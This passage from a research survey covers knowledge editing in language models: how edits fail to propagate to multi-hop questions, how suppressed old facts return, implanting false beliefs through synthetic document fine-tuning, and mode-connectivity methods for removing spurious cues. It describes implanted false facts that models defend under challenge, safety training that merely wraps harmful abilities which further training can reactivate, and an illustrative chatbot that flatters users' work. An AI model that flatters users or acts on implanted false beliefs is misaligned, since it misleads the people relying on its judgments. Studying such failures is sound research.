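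Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked when they asked about the new fact directly, and only questions for which the model already knew the other facts it needed, so failed edits and missing knowledge don't explain the low scores. The birth-year question belongs to Compositionality I, where MEND scored 17%. In Compositionality II the answer does repeat the edit's words, but the question never names the subject, and MEND scored even lower. MEND had the highest score only on logical generalisation. The relation specificity scores show a failure of locality, because all three editors made the model lose more than 60% of the other facts it had known about the subject.

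Average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editors. Scores for aliases were high, at least 86.8% in every setting. Scores were lowest where an edit had many consequences. For example, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for logical generalisation on randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% on popular ones.

When ROME edits failed to carry over to related facts, they had usually disturbed those facts without correcting them. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 such failures on each of three models. The model gave the old answer in 20 to 27% of them and declined to answer, with words such as "unknown", in 31 to 45%. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

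The models often predicted the consequences correctly when the prompt included the new fact. Cohen and colleagues tested this without changing the weights, by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA-7B.

### MQuAKE and longer chains

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested chains of two, three and four hops. In one question, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The true chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the edited model should answer "Beijing".

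The dataset includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately. Each chain came with three wordings of the question, and the model passed a chain if it answered at least one of them correctly. The table gives percentages for GPT-J on 3,000 chains with false edits. In the last column, the prompt contained worked examples that led the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

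| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, the model could recall every fact in 91% of the chains but answered only 7% of the chain questions. Editing caused only the drop from 40.5% to 7%, since the unedited model also failed most chains whose facts it knew. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editors were "hard coding" facts into the model by changing weights locally. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models generally do worse as the number of steps grows.

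Zhong and colleagues also built 1,868 questions from real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. MEND answered 16.0% of these correctly when answering directly and 38.2% with written reasoning, not far below the unedited model's 46.8% on the original facts. Written reasoning raised ROME's score from 0.3% to 11.3% and MEMIT's from 0.3% to 4.8%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND suits relations such as "head of state". But its advantage depended on making few edits, and its score with reasoning fell to 4.6% when the edits for all 1,868 questions were in the model at once.

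Their own method, MeLLo, stores the edits as sentences outside the model. It has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each and check the answer against the closest stored edit. With GPT-J, this raised accuracy to 38.9% on the false edits and 85.9% on the real updates.

### Old answers that come back

An edit can also fail on the fact it changed. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to change Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model then completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump". But when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before that prompt, the model returned to "Joe Biden". Xie and colleagues call this *superficial editing*.

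The table gives the percentage of cases in which the old answer returned when one of three kinds of text came before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question like the one about Biden.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
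| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues filtered the test set for cases where the problem occurs, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in ordinary use. Some of the reversals may also be the model copying the old answer, which every added text mentions. MEND's lower figures don't establish that its edits go deeper. Its locality scores in the same test were 40 to 51%, against 83 to 85% for ROME, so its edits may just favor the new answer more strongly on every prompt.

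To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. Copying early-layer vectors at the last token of the subject made the new answer less probable but did little to raise the old one's probability. Copying late-layer vectors at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new. They traced this late-layer effect to certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama model cut the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%, so the heads are one cause among several. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, so they leave in place whatever these heads encode about the old fact.

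Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from ROME's formula in *Keys to Robust Edits*. The edit adds a new value to the layer's output without removing the old ones, so the new value has to outweigh the old answer each time. Its strength scales with the similarity between the prompt's key and the edited key. On Llama-2, this similarity generally fell from 1 to below 0.4 when they rephrased the subject, and to between 0.2 and 0.9 when they added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt. So after an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica, the model can still answer "Europe" when asked about the "Republic of Slovenia".

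In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues recovered old facts by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that determines which entries of an edited matrix to keep. They trained it to make old answers more probable than new ones while removing few weights and keeping the model's outputs close to the original's. They then applied the same mask to edits of facts that were not used in training.

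| Editor and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer (%) | Unseen edits where the old answer beat the new (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 70 |

Without the mask, the old answer won in at most 7% of cases. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer to about 35 times its normal strength. Later attention layers then responded strongly to that signal, while later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the excess attention. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

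It is not very surprising that the old facts survive, because an edited matrix is the old matrix plus a change, and the rest of the network is untouched. Anything that disables the change is therefore likely to bring the old answer back. The stronger finding is that one set of weight positions brings back the old answer for thousands of different facts. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, also found that middle and late attention layers promote the new answer in successful edits, although MLP layers help to suppress the old one.

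Holmov and colleagues suggest that edits fail to propagate because they suppress the old fact without removing it. This is plausible, since a model that still holds the old fact may use it in any computation the edit doesn't affect. But their experiments measured recall of the edited facts, not of the facts' consequences. They also left out MEND because its editor networks take a lot of compute to train, so it is still unknown whether MEND's edits suppress old facts in the same way.

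### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They call this *belief depth* and break it into generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality means that the model uses the fact in related tasks, not only in paraphrases. They implanted 24 false facts, grouped into four levels of plausibility, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time in most experiments.

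| Group | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

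For each fact, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. They then compared three ways of implanting it:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and Slocum and colleagues used the most effective.
- For AlphaEdit, which protects the directions that old facts use, they broke the description into single-sentence edits.
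- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a model wrote 40,000 varied documents consistent with the description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks that were related to a false fact but didn't ask about it directly. For the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They used another model to classify each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and dropped ambiguous answers. Prompting and document fine-tuning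 both led the model to use the false facts in these tasks, except for some of the blatant ones. AlphaEdit did not, and often implanted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent whole.

In the robustness tests, the model was told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. It was also asked to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and a second model argued against the fact over four turns. The model abandoned facts implanted by prompting or AlphaEdit. It mostly kept those implanted by document fine-tuning, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model that they were true. Blatant falsehoods were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

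Slocum and colleagues used document fine-tuning to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to whether the model stuck to the implanted facts. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal vectors, worked well on ordinary general-knowledge statements. When prompting or document fine-tuning had implanted a false fact, the probes usually classed the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most blatantly false facts.

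In a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together and left 20 more facts out of the training. They trained probes specifically to separate the false facts from the true ones, and tested each probe on a fact excluded from that probe's training. After document fine-tuning, the probes still detected most of the false facts, but they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model treats a fact as false, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe could be detecting that difference.

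Document fine-tuning does better in this comparison partly because it supplies more evidence. AlphaEdit worked from the same description, but the 40,000 documents showed the fact and its consequences in many settings. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned on paraphrases of the description instead, the fact generalised less well, and they identify the variety of the documents as a key reason for the method's success. The method therefore relies on training on many uses of a fact, unlike an editor that changes one answer with one edit pair.

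### Chat models that reason before answering

Recent chat models can apply an edited fact to its consequences much better than MQuAKE suggested, even with old editors. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues used the false facts from EVOKE and asked edited models multi-hop questions as ordinary user messages, with no examples and no instruction to reason. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for agreement with the inserted fact and its consequences, and they rescaled the scores to a maximum of 100.

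| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT scored above 50 on all three models. The unedited models scored close to zero, so the edits must have caused the new answers. Human raters largely agreed with the automatic scores.

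The same models scored much worse on EVOKE's older test, which presents a multi-hop question as unfinished text and compares the probabilities of two continuations. After a MEMIT edit, Llama gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct answer derived from it in 43% of these cases. For the birth-year question, that would mean favouring "Andy Burnham" over "1970".

Most of the difference seems to come from reasoning in words. Qwen3.5-9B worked through the chain step by step in 81% of the questions it answered correctly after a ROME edit. The unedited model did so in 75%, so this is how it normally handles such questions. Once the model has written "the prime minister is Andy Burnham", the new fact is part of the text, and the model needs only its existing knowledge of Burnham to continue. Cohen and colleagues did something similar by hand when they put the new fact in the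 prompt.

The scores fit this explanation. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of replies received full marks and 24% received zero, as expected if the model either recalled the new fact and completed the chain or never used the fact. Stronger models also did better, with MEMIT's score rising from 47 on Qwen1.5-0.5B to about 60 on Qwen3.5-9B, but the four models come from different families and differ in more than reasoning ability.

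MEND benefited much less. On Llama it gave the new answer to 99% of the edited questions, but its multi-hop score was only 9.6. Weak generality may explain part of this low score, since MEND's edits reached 78% of paraphrases on Llama, compared with 99% for ROME. It can't explain all of it, because MEND's edits reached only 67% of paraphrases on Mistral, yet its multi-hop score was higher there than on Llama.

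Ye and colleagues' results show that a weight change can supply one fact in a chain of reasoning reliably enough for the model to reason from it. They don't show that the change altered how the weights connect the prime minister's office to a birth year, or that the old fact is gone. A model could still hold the old fact in suppressed form, as Holmov and colleagues describe, while writing the new one and reasoning correctly from it. In the remaining 19% of correct answers, the model gave the final answer without first working through the chain, so some edits may also have spread inside the network, but these cases are too few and too open to other explanations to establish that.

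AlphaEdit's poor results in Slocum and colleagues' tests, which also used a capable chat model, are compatible with ROME's and MEMIT's good ones here. A multi-hop question about the prime minister's birth year names the office, so a model that breaks it into steps will generate the edited question, who the prime minister is. A request to write code for a smart oven contains no such prompt. The model has to supply the baking temperature unasked, so there is little to trigger an edit tied to one question.

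## What it means to change a mechanism

Suppose an image classifier has learned to tell cows from camels by the ground they stand on, because almost every cow in its training photographs stood on grass and almost every camel on sand. The classifier answers "camel" for a photograph of a cow on a beach. An engineer can edit the model so that it answers "cow" for this photograph and for cropped or brightened copies of it. But the model still relies on the ground, so it will probably call the next cow on a beach a camel too.

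Making the classifier rely on the animal's shape would correct its predictions for both photographs and for every photograph of a camel in a meadow. It would change the model's answers exactly where shape and background disagree. Those photographs may look nothing alike, because they share only the reason the model got them wrong, whereas the inputs in an edit's equivalence neighbourhood are all variants of one input.

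The grass is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but should not decide it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana and colleagues point out that backgrounds correlate with object categories in most vision datasets because of how people select the pictures. Networks also tend to learn the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. Lubana and colleagues trained a small network on data in which a simple attribute and a complex one each predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the complex attribute did not affect the loss, but randomising the simple one multiplied it by about 20.

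### Defining a mechanism by what a model ignores

Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanism by the input changes that don't affect its performance. They assume that a process G generates each image x and its label y from a list of hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_m), such as an animal's shape, the background and the lighting, so that (x, y) = G(z). They also assume that every image corresponds to exactly one list of factors.

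An *intervention* A_i sets factor z_i to some value α and leaves the other factors alone. Applying it to every image in a dataset D gives a counterfactual dataset, E(D; A_i^α), which has the same pictures with one thing changed and the original labels. A model f with weights θ is *invariant* to the intervention if its loss stays the same on average over the possible values of α:

L(f(D; θ)) = E_α[ L(f(E(D; A_i^α); θ)) ]

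Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the model with parameters θ is invariant. Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same interventions, that is, if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

For an example with two factors, suppose three classifiers correctly label 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. One intervention randomly gives each photograph a background of grass or sand. The other randomly replaces each animal with a cow or a camel but keeps the original label, so errors measure how much the answer depends on the animal.

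| Classifier answers "cow" if it finds | Errors on original photographs | Errors with random background | Errors with random animal | Invariant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0% | 50% | 0% | Animal |
| A cow's shape | 0% | 0% | 50% | Background |
| A cow's shape and grass | 0% | 25% | 25% | Neither |

These three models have the same ordinary accuracy, but no two of them are mechanistically similar. If an engineer uses a perfectly local edit to correct the first classifier's answer to a single cow on sand, the classifier's errors with random backgrounds fall from 500 to 499. Making the classifier rely on shape reduces those errors to zero. Neither change alters any answer on the original 1,000 photographs.

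An engineer could also correct all 500 errors one at a time. The model would then pass the test on these photographs but might still fail on new ones, so a fair test needs images that were not used in the correction.

The same definition suggests why a factual edit does not count as a change of mechanism. A well-behaved model's answer depends on the office and the country in the question, not on the wording, both before and after an edit changes that answer from "Theresa May" to "Boris Johnson".

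The definition has weaknesses. It is all or nothing, but real networks are rarely exactly invariant to anything, so experimenters have to decide how large a change in accuracy to ignore. The result also depends on which factors they test. Two classifiers that both ignore background would count as similar in a test of background alone, even if one relied on colour and the other on shape.

Testing one factor at a time can also mislead, because a model that relies on several spurious cues could pass every single-factor test. Lubana and colleagues state that a model invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that each intervention leaves every individual prediction the same, even on images that another intervention has already altered, which is stricter than requiring the average loss to stay the same. Suppose three cues all match the label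 and a model predicts whichever class most of them indicate. Randomising any one cue causes no errors, because the other two still form a majority, but randomising two of them causes errors on a quarter of the images when there are two classes.

### Behaviour and internal circuits

Many researchers use "mechanism" for something inside the network. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which examines how language model researchers use the word, gives a narrow technical sense in which a causal mechanism explains some or all of the path from input to output through the model's intermediate representations. Researchers often describe such a mechanism as a circuit, a group of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a task.

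Two networks can have the same mechanism in one of these senses but not in the other. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some use an algorithm called "Clock", while others with a similar structure use a different one called "Pizza". A Clock network and a Pizza network that both add correctly depend on the same two numbers, so they are mechanistically similar by Lubana and colleagues' definition, although their circuits differ.

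The two senses are complementary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, since researchers often learn what an internal component does by altering it and measuring the effect on behaviour. The behavioural sense is practical for judging an edited model because an engineer can test it without knowing the circuit. Its main drawback is that it can't distinguish a rule that is gone from one that is still in the weights but doesn't affect the test results.

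*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that reliance on spurious cues was spread across layers in the vision models it examined. Earlier layers mostly contributed by picking up the cue, and later layers by losing the features that should decide the answer. Changing a single layer might still remove this reliance, since Hase and colleagues found that, for facts, where a model carries information was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

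### Where the contrast with model editing comes from

The contrast between local edits and changes of mechanism comes from the related-work section of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, where Lubana and colleagues call earlier model editing "local" in input space and say that they want to change "the specific rules or mechanisms the model implements" instead. Their edits are also targeted, since they want to make a model ignore a feature that it used to rely on, or the reverse, while keeping all its other invariances. But they target a factor, and changing how a model uses one factor may alter its answers to thousands of inputs.

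In an appendix, they conclude that this difference in goals makes editing methods "inappropriate for our setup". They didn't test MEND or any other editor, and compared their own method only with training from scratch and forms of fine-tuning. Their conclusion therefore rests on what editors are designed to do, and a tool can sometimes do more than its designers intended. Their description of editing also fits MEND and Editable Training better than it fits a third paper they cite, which is about rewriting a classifier's prediction rules.

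### Straight lines between two models

The paper's own method grew out of a question about the geometry of trained networks. Suppose two networks have the same architecture and weights θ₁ and θ₂. Blending the weights gives a straight line of networks between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of the two. The networks are *linearly connected* on a dataset if the loss along the line never exceeds the same blend of the losses at its ends:

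L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)

A stretch where the loss rises above this limit is a *barrier*.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but the network halfway between them has weights (0, 0) and always returns zero. In larger networks, reordering the neurons has a similar effect. Lubana and colleagues therefore look for barriers that remain after an algorithm has matched up the two networks' neurons as well as it can.

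*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that two networks are often linearly connected when they share the early part of their training or when researchers have aligned their neurons. A fine-tuned model shares its early training with the original. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the model stays in the same low-loss region, or basin, as the original.

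Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two well-trained networks can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for such symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 image classifiers, some on images with an artificial cue and others on images without one. They found curved paths of low loss between models trained with the cue and models trained without it, but no straight ones, even after matching the neurons.

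They also fine-tuned the cue-reliant models for 100 passes through images without the cue. With a small or medium learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the models usually stayed linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier separated the models from the originals, and they no longer relied on the cue. However, if the cue had predicted the label perfectly in the original training, the models had learned nothing else they could use, so even fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate had to build a new mechanism.

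This evidence supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Lubana and colleagues prove that two networks with one hidden layer can't be linearly connected if they rely on attributes of different complexity. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier between two networks implies different mechanisms, so it remains open even for this simple case. A Clock network and a Pizza network of the same size would be a natural test, because a barrier between them that no symmetry explains would be a counterexample.

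A path without a barrier doesn't establish that two models share a mechanism either. Lubana and colleagues say that dissimilar models may be linearly connected, for example if they rely on attributes of similar complexity, although they expect this to be rare in practice.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, training a model to have a barrier between itself and its old weights should change its mechanism. *Connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT) applies this idea. It starts from a model with weights θ_C that relies on a cue, and it needs two datasets: D_C, whose images contain the cue, and a small "clean" set, D_NC, whose images do not. It then minimises

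L = L_CE + L_B + L_I / K

where K is the number of classes.

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, which keeps the model accurate without the cue.

To compute the barrier loss, L_B, the procedure picks a point at each step on the straight line between the current weights and θ_C, usually near the middle, and measures that blended network's loss on images with the cue. L_B is the distance between this loss and 1, so training pushes the blended network's loss towards 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right answer. Without such a target, training could increase the barrier without limit.

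For each class, the invariance loss L_I averages the network's internal vectors just before the final layer, once over images with the cue and once over images without it, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages. If boats with and without the cue produce the same average vector, the final layer is less likely to treat them differently. Because the loss uses averages, the engineer does not need a version of each image with the cue and another without it.

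The barrier term moves the model away from its old mechanism but doesn't determine the new one. The invariance term specifies which feature the new mechanism should ignore.

### The test with a box in the image

For the main test, Lubana and colleagues added a three-by-three-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that indicated the class. They trained ResNet-18 models on 47,500 images, with the box in 60 to 90% of them, and kept 2,500 images without boxes for fine-tuning. They measured accuracy on four versions of the test images: without a box, with the box in the position that matches the label, with the box in a random position, and with the box in the matching position but a random picture behind it. On the last version, a model that ignores the box should score about 10%, which is chance.

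The table gives the results, in percent, for models first trained with the box in 60% of images. The last row is for a model trained only on the 2,500 clean images.

| Method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
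| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After ordinary fine-tuning with a medium learning rate, the model still gave the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time when the picture was random. The model had learned to recognise the objects, with 75.7% accuracy when there was no box, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position, so the box usually overrode the picture. After CBFT, accuracy with a randomly placed box was 73.4%, and the model gave the class indicated by the box only 8.75% of the time when the picture was random. Its predictions therefore depended almost entirely on the picture.

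On images without a box, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than CBFT. An engineer who tested only on clean images would have chosen the model that still relied on the box. Training from scratch also produced a model that did not rely on the box, but 2,500 images were too few to make it accurate. CBFT kept much of what the original model had learned about the objects.

Lubana and colleagues tested the method without each of its two special terms and found that the effect depended on the dataset. These results are for models trained with the cue in 70% of images. On CIFAR-10, the method worked fairly well without the barrier term. Accuracy with a random box was 72.1%, against 72.3% for the full method, though with a random picture the model followed the box 18.6% of the time instead of 8.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a coloured box as its cue, the barrier term was essential.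 Without it, the model followed the box 88.9% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the full method.

The invariance term mattered most on Dominoes, a dataset that joins each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing that indicates the class. Without this term, accuracy was 74.6% when the clothing was absent but only 28.2% when it matched the label. The model had learned to treat the clothing as evidence against the class it indicated. This mechanism differs from the original, as the barrier term requires, but it still depends on the clothing, which the method was meant to prevent.

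CBFT was also less successful when the task was hard and the cue was common. On CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of the training images, the CBFT model still followed the box over a random picture 46% of the time.

All these cues were artificial, and the models were small image classifiers. The engineer must also know what the cue is and have images both with and without it. These requirements are easy to meet for a box that an experimenter added, but each may be difficult to meet for a behavior that a large model learned from the web.

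Hospital X-rays present a more realistic version of the problem because they often carry printed annotations. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an attention head that focused on such annotations in 123 chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning on chest X-rays, the head still did so in 121 of them. The annotations still helped to predict the label in the fine-tuning data, so ignoring them would not have lowered the loss. This fine-tuning data was not clean, but in the box experiment ordinary fine-tuning failed even with clean data.

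### When fine-tuning adds a wrapper

Later work looked inside fine-tuned models to see what had happened to the old mechanism. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), a project that Lubana co-led, Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count one letter in a string, such as a, and then fine-tuned them to count another, such as b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

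Models that had rarely counted b's before took this shortcut, and failed on strings where the pattern did not hold. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*, a small change over an ability that is still intact. When fine-tuning was gentle, they could restore much of the model's accuracy at counting a's by deleting just 5 to 15 neurons. They could also recover the number of a's from the model's internal vectors with a simple classifier.

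They found the same pattern in language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12%, and 30 steps of retraining raised it to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

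The control matters because relearning alone is weak evidence. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that a language model relearned a grammatical task after training on corrupted examples had disrupted its performance. But a model might learn such a task from correct examples even if nothing of the old mechanism remained. The faster recovery in Jain and colleagues' test suggests that something had survived.

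The same thing seems to happen in much larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes an argument that safety training often acts as a wrapper that suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that further training, for example in reasoning, can also mask a model's safety mechanisms, and that these work again once researchers remove the overactive parts masking them.

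Models that never acquired an ability may be harder to corrupt. The survey describes language models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers limited dangerous content in the original training data. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats.

These results limit what a behavioural test can establish. A model with a wrapped rule may be invariant to the right factors on every test image, and so count as having a new mechanism, even though a little further training would bring the old rule back. Holmov and colleagues similarly recovered old answers about single facts from models edited with ROME and MEMIT.

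### Tests on language models

The closest counterpart to the image experiments is in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", although both use nearly the same words. A model that relies on shared words would accept both inferences.

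All the models started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. But some relied on shared words, while others were sensitive to sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues tested the models on sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words, then compared the five best models with the five worst. Models within each group tended to be well connected by straight lines, but there were barriers between the groups.

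More training did not reliably help. In a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, models near the edge of the shortcut group sometimes drifted towards the better group, but those near its centre became more firmly settled in it. These results fit the conjecture, but the two groups of sentence-judging models also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, so the barriers may partly reflect that difference.

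Tests on larger models have measured connectivity but not the mechanisms themselves. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, blended the blocks of original language models with those of their instruction-tuned versions and found no barrier for four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This would be expected if instruction tuning left most mechanisms in place, but it doesn't establish that the mechanisms are the same, because dissimilar models can also be connected.

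The loss rose steeply for Llama-3.2-1B and for versions of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code or mathematics. Wang describes it as rising all the way from the specialised model to the original. On a path between two working models, the loss should fall again as it nears the second. Part of the rise may therefore come from layers outside the blocks, which the test seems to have left at the specialised model's values.

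*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) applies the idea to unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training data from a model. Cheng and Amiri compared models after unlearning with models retrained without the data. Most unlearning methods produced models that were not smoothly connected to the retrained ones on measures of forgetting, even when both kinds of model were similarly useful. Cheng and Amiri conclude that these methods work by different mechanisms from retraining. The conjecture allows inference in this direction, from the lack of a smooth connection to a difference in mechanism.

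They also conclude from the smooth path that one method, NPO, is mechanistically similar to retraining. The conjecture does not support this reverse inference, from connection to a shared mechanism. Their own results give reason for caution, because along one smooth path between two unlearned models, a measure of privacy leakage moved from one end of its range to the other while scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge hardly changed.

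These language-model studies show that the link between barriers and behaviour may extend beyond image classifiers. None of them used connectivity-based fine-tuning, so they did not test whether it could remove a habit from a large language model.

### An illustration: flattery

The distinction could matter for AI safety. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, so its opinion of a poem depends on both the poem's quality and whether the user claims to have written it. A user shares a weak poem of their own, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. An engineer then edits the model so that it points out the poem's forced rhymes, however the user words the request. But when the next user shares a weak business plan, the chatbot still praises it.

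Removing the tendency would mean making the chatbot judge work the same way whoever wrote it, for business plans and computer code as well as poems. The chatbot could still be gentler when speaking to the author, as long as its view of the work stayed the same. An engineer could test this by submitting each piece of work twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If 100 pieces average 8 out of 10 as the user's own and 5 as a stranger's, correcting one rating from 8 to 5 reduces the average gap from 3 points to 2.97.

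Even a gap of zero would need careful interpretation. The chatbot might still respond to other signs of what the user hopes to hear, such as "I spent months on this", which a test of authorship alone would miss. It might also have learned only a wrapper that suppresses the old habit, so a little further training on something else could bring the flattery back.

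## Why MEND's training steers it away from broad changes

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* sets editing methods aside because of their intended purpose. MEND's training gives more specific reasons to expect that it would seldom change a mechanism. The outer loss rewards the new answer only on rewordings of one input and penalises changed outputs on random inputs. A single correction is also consistent with many different rules, and every sample edit in MEND's training data concerns one fact or one passage of text. These claims vary in strength, and experiments address only some of them.

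### What the outer loss rewards

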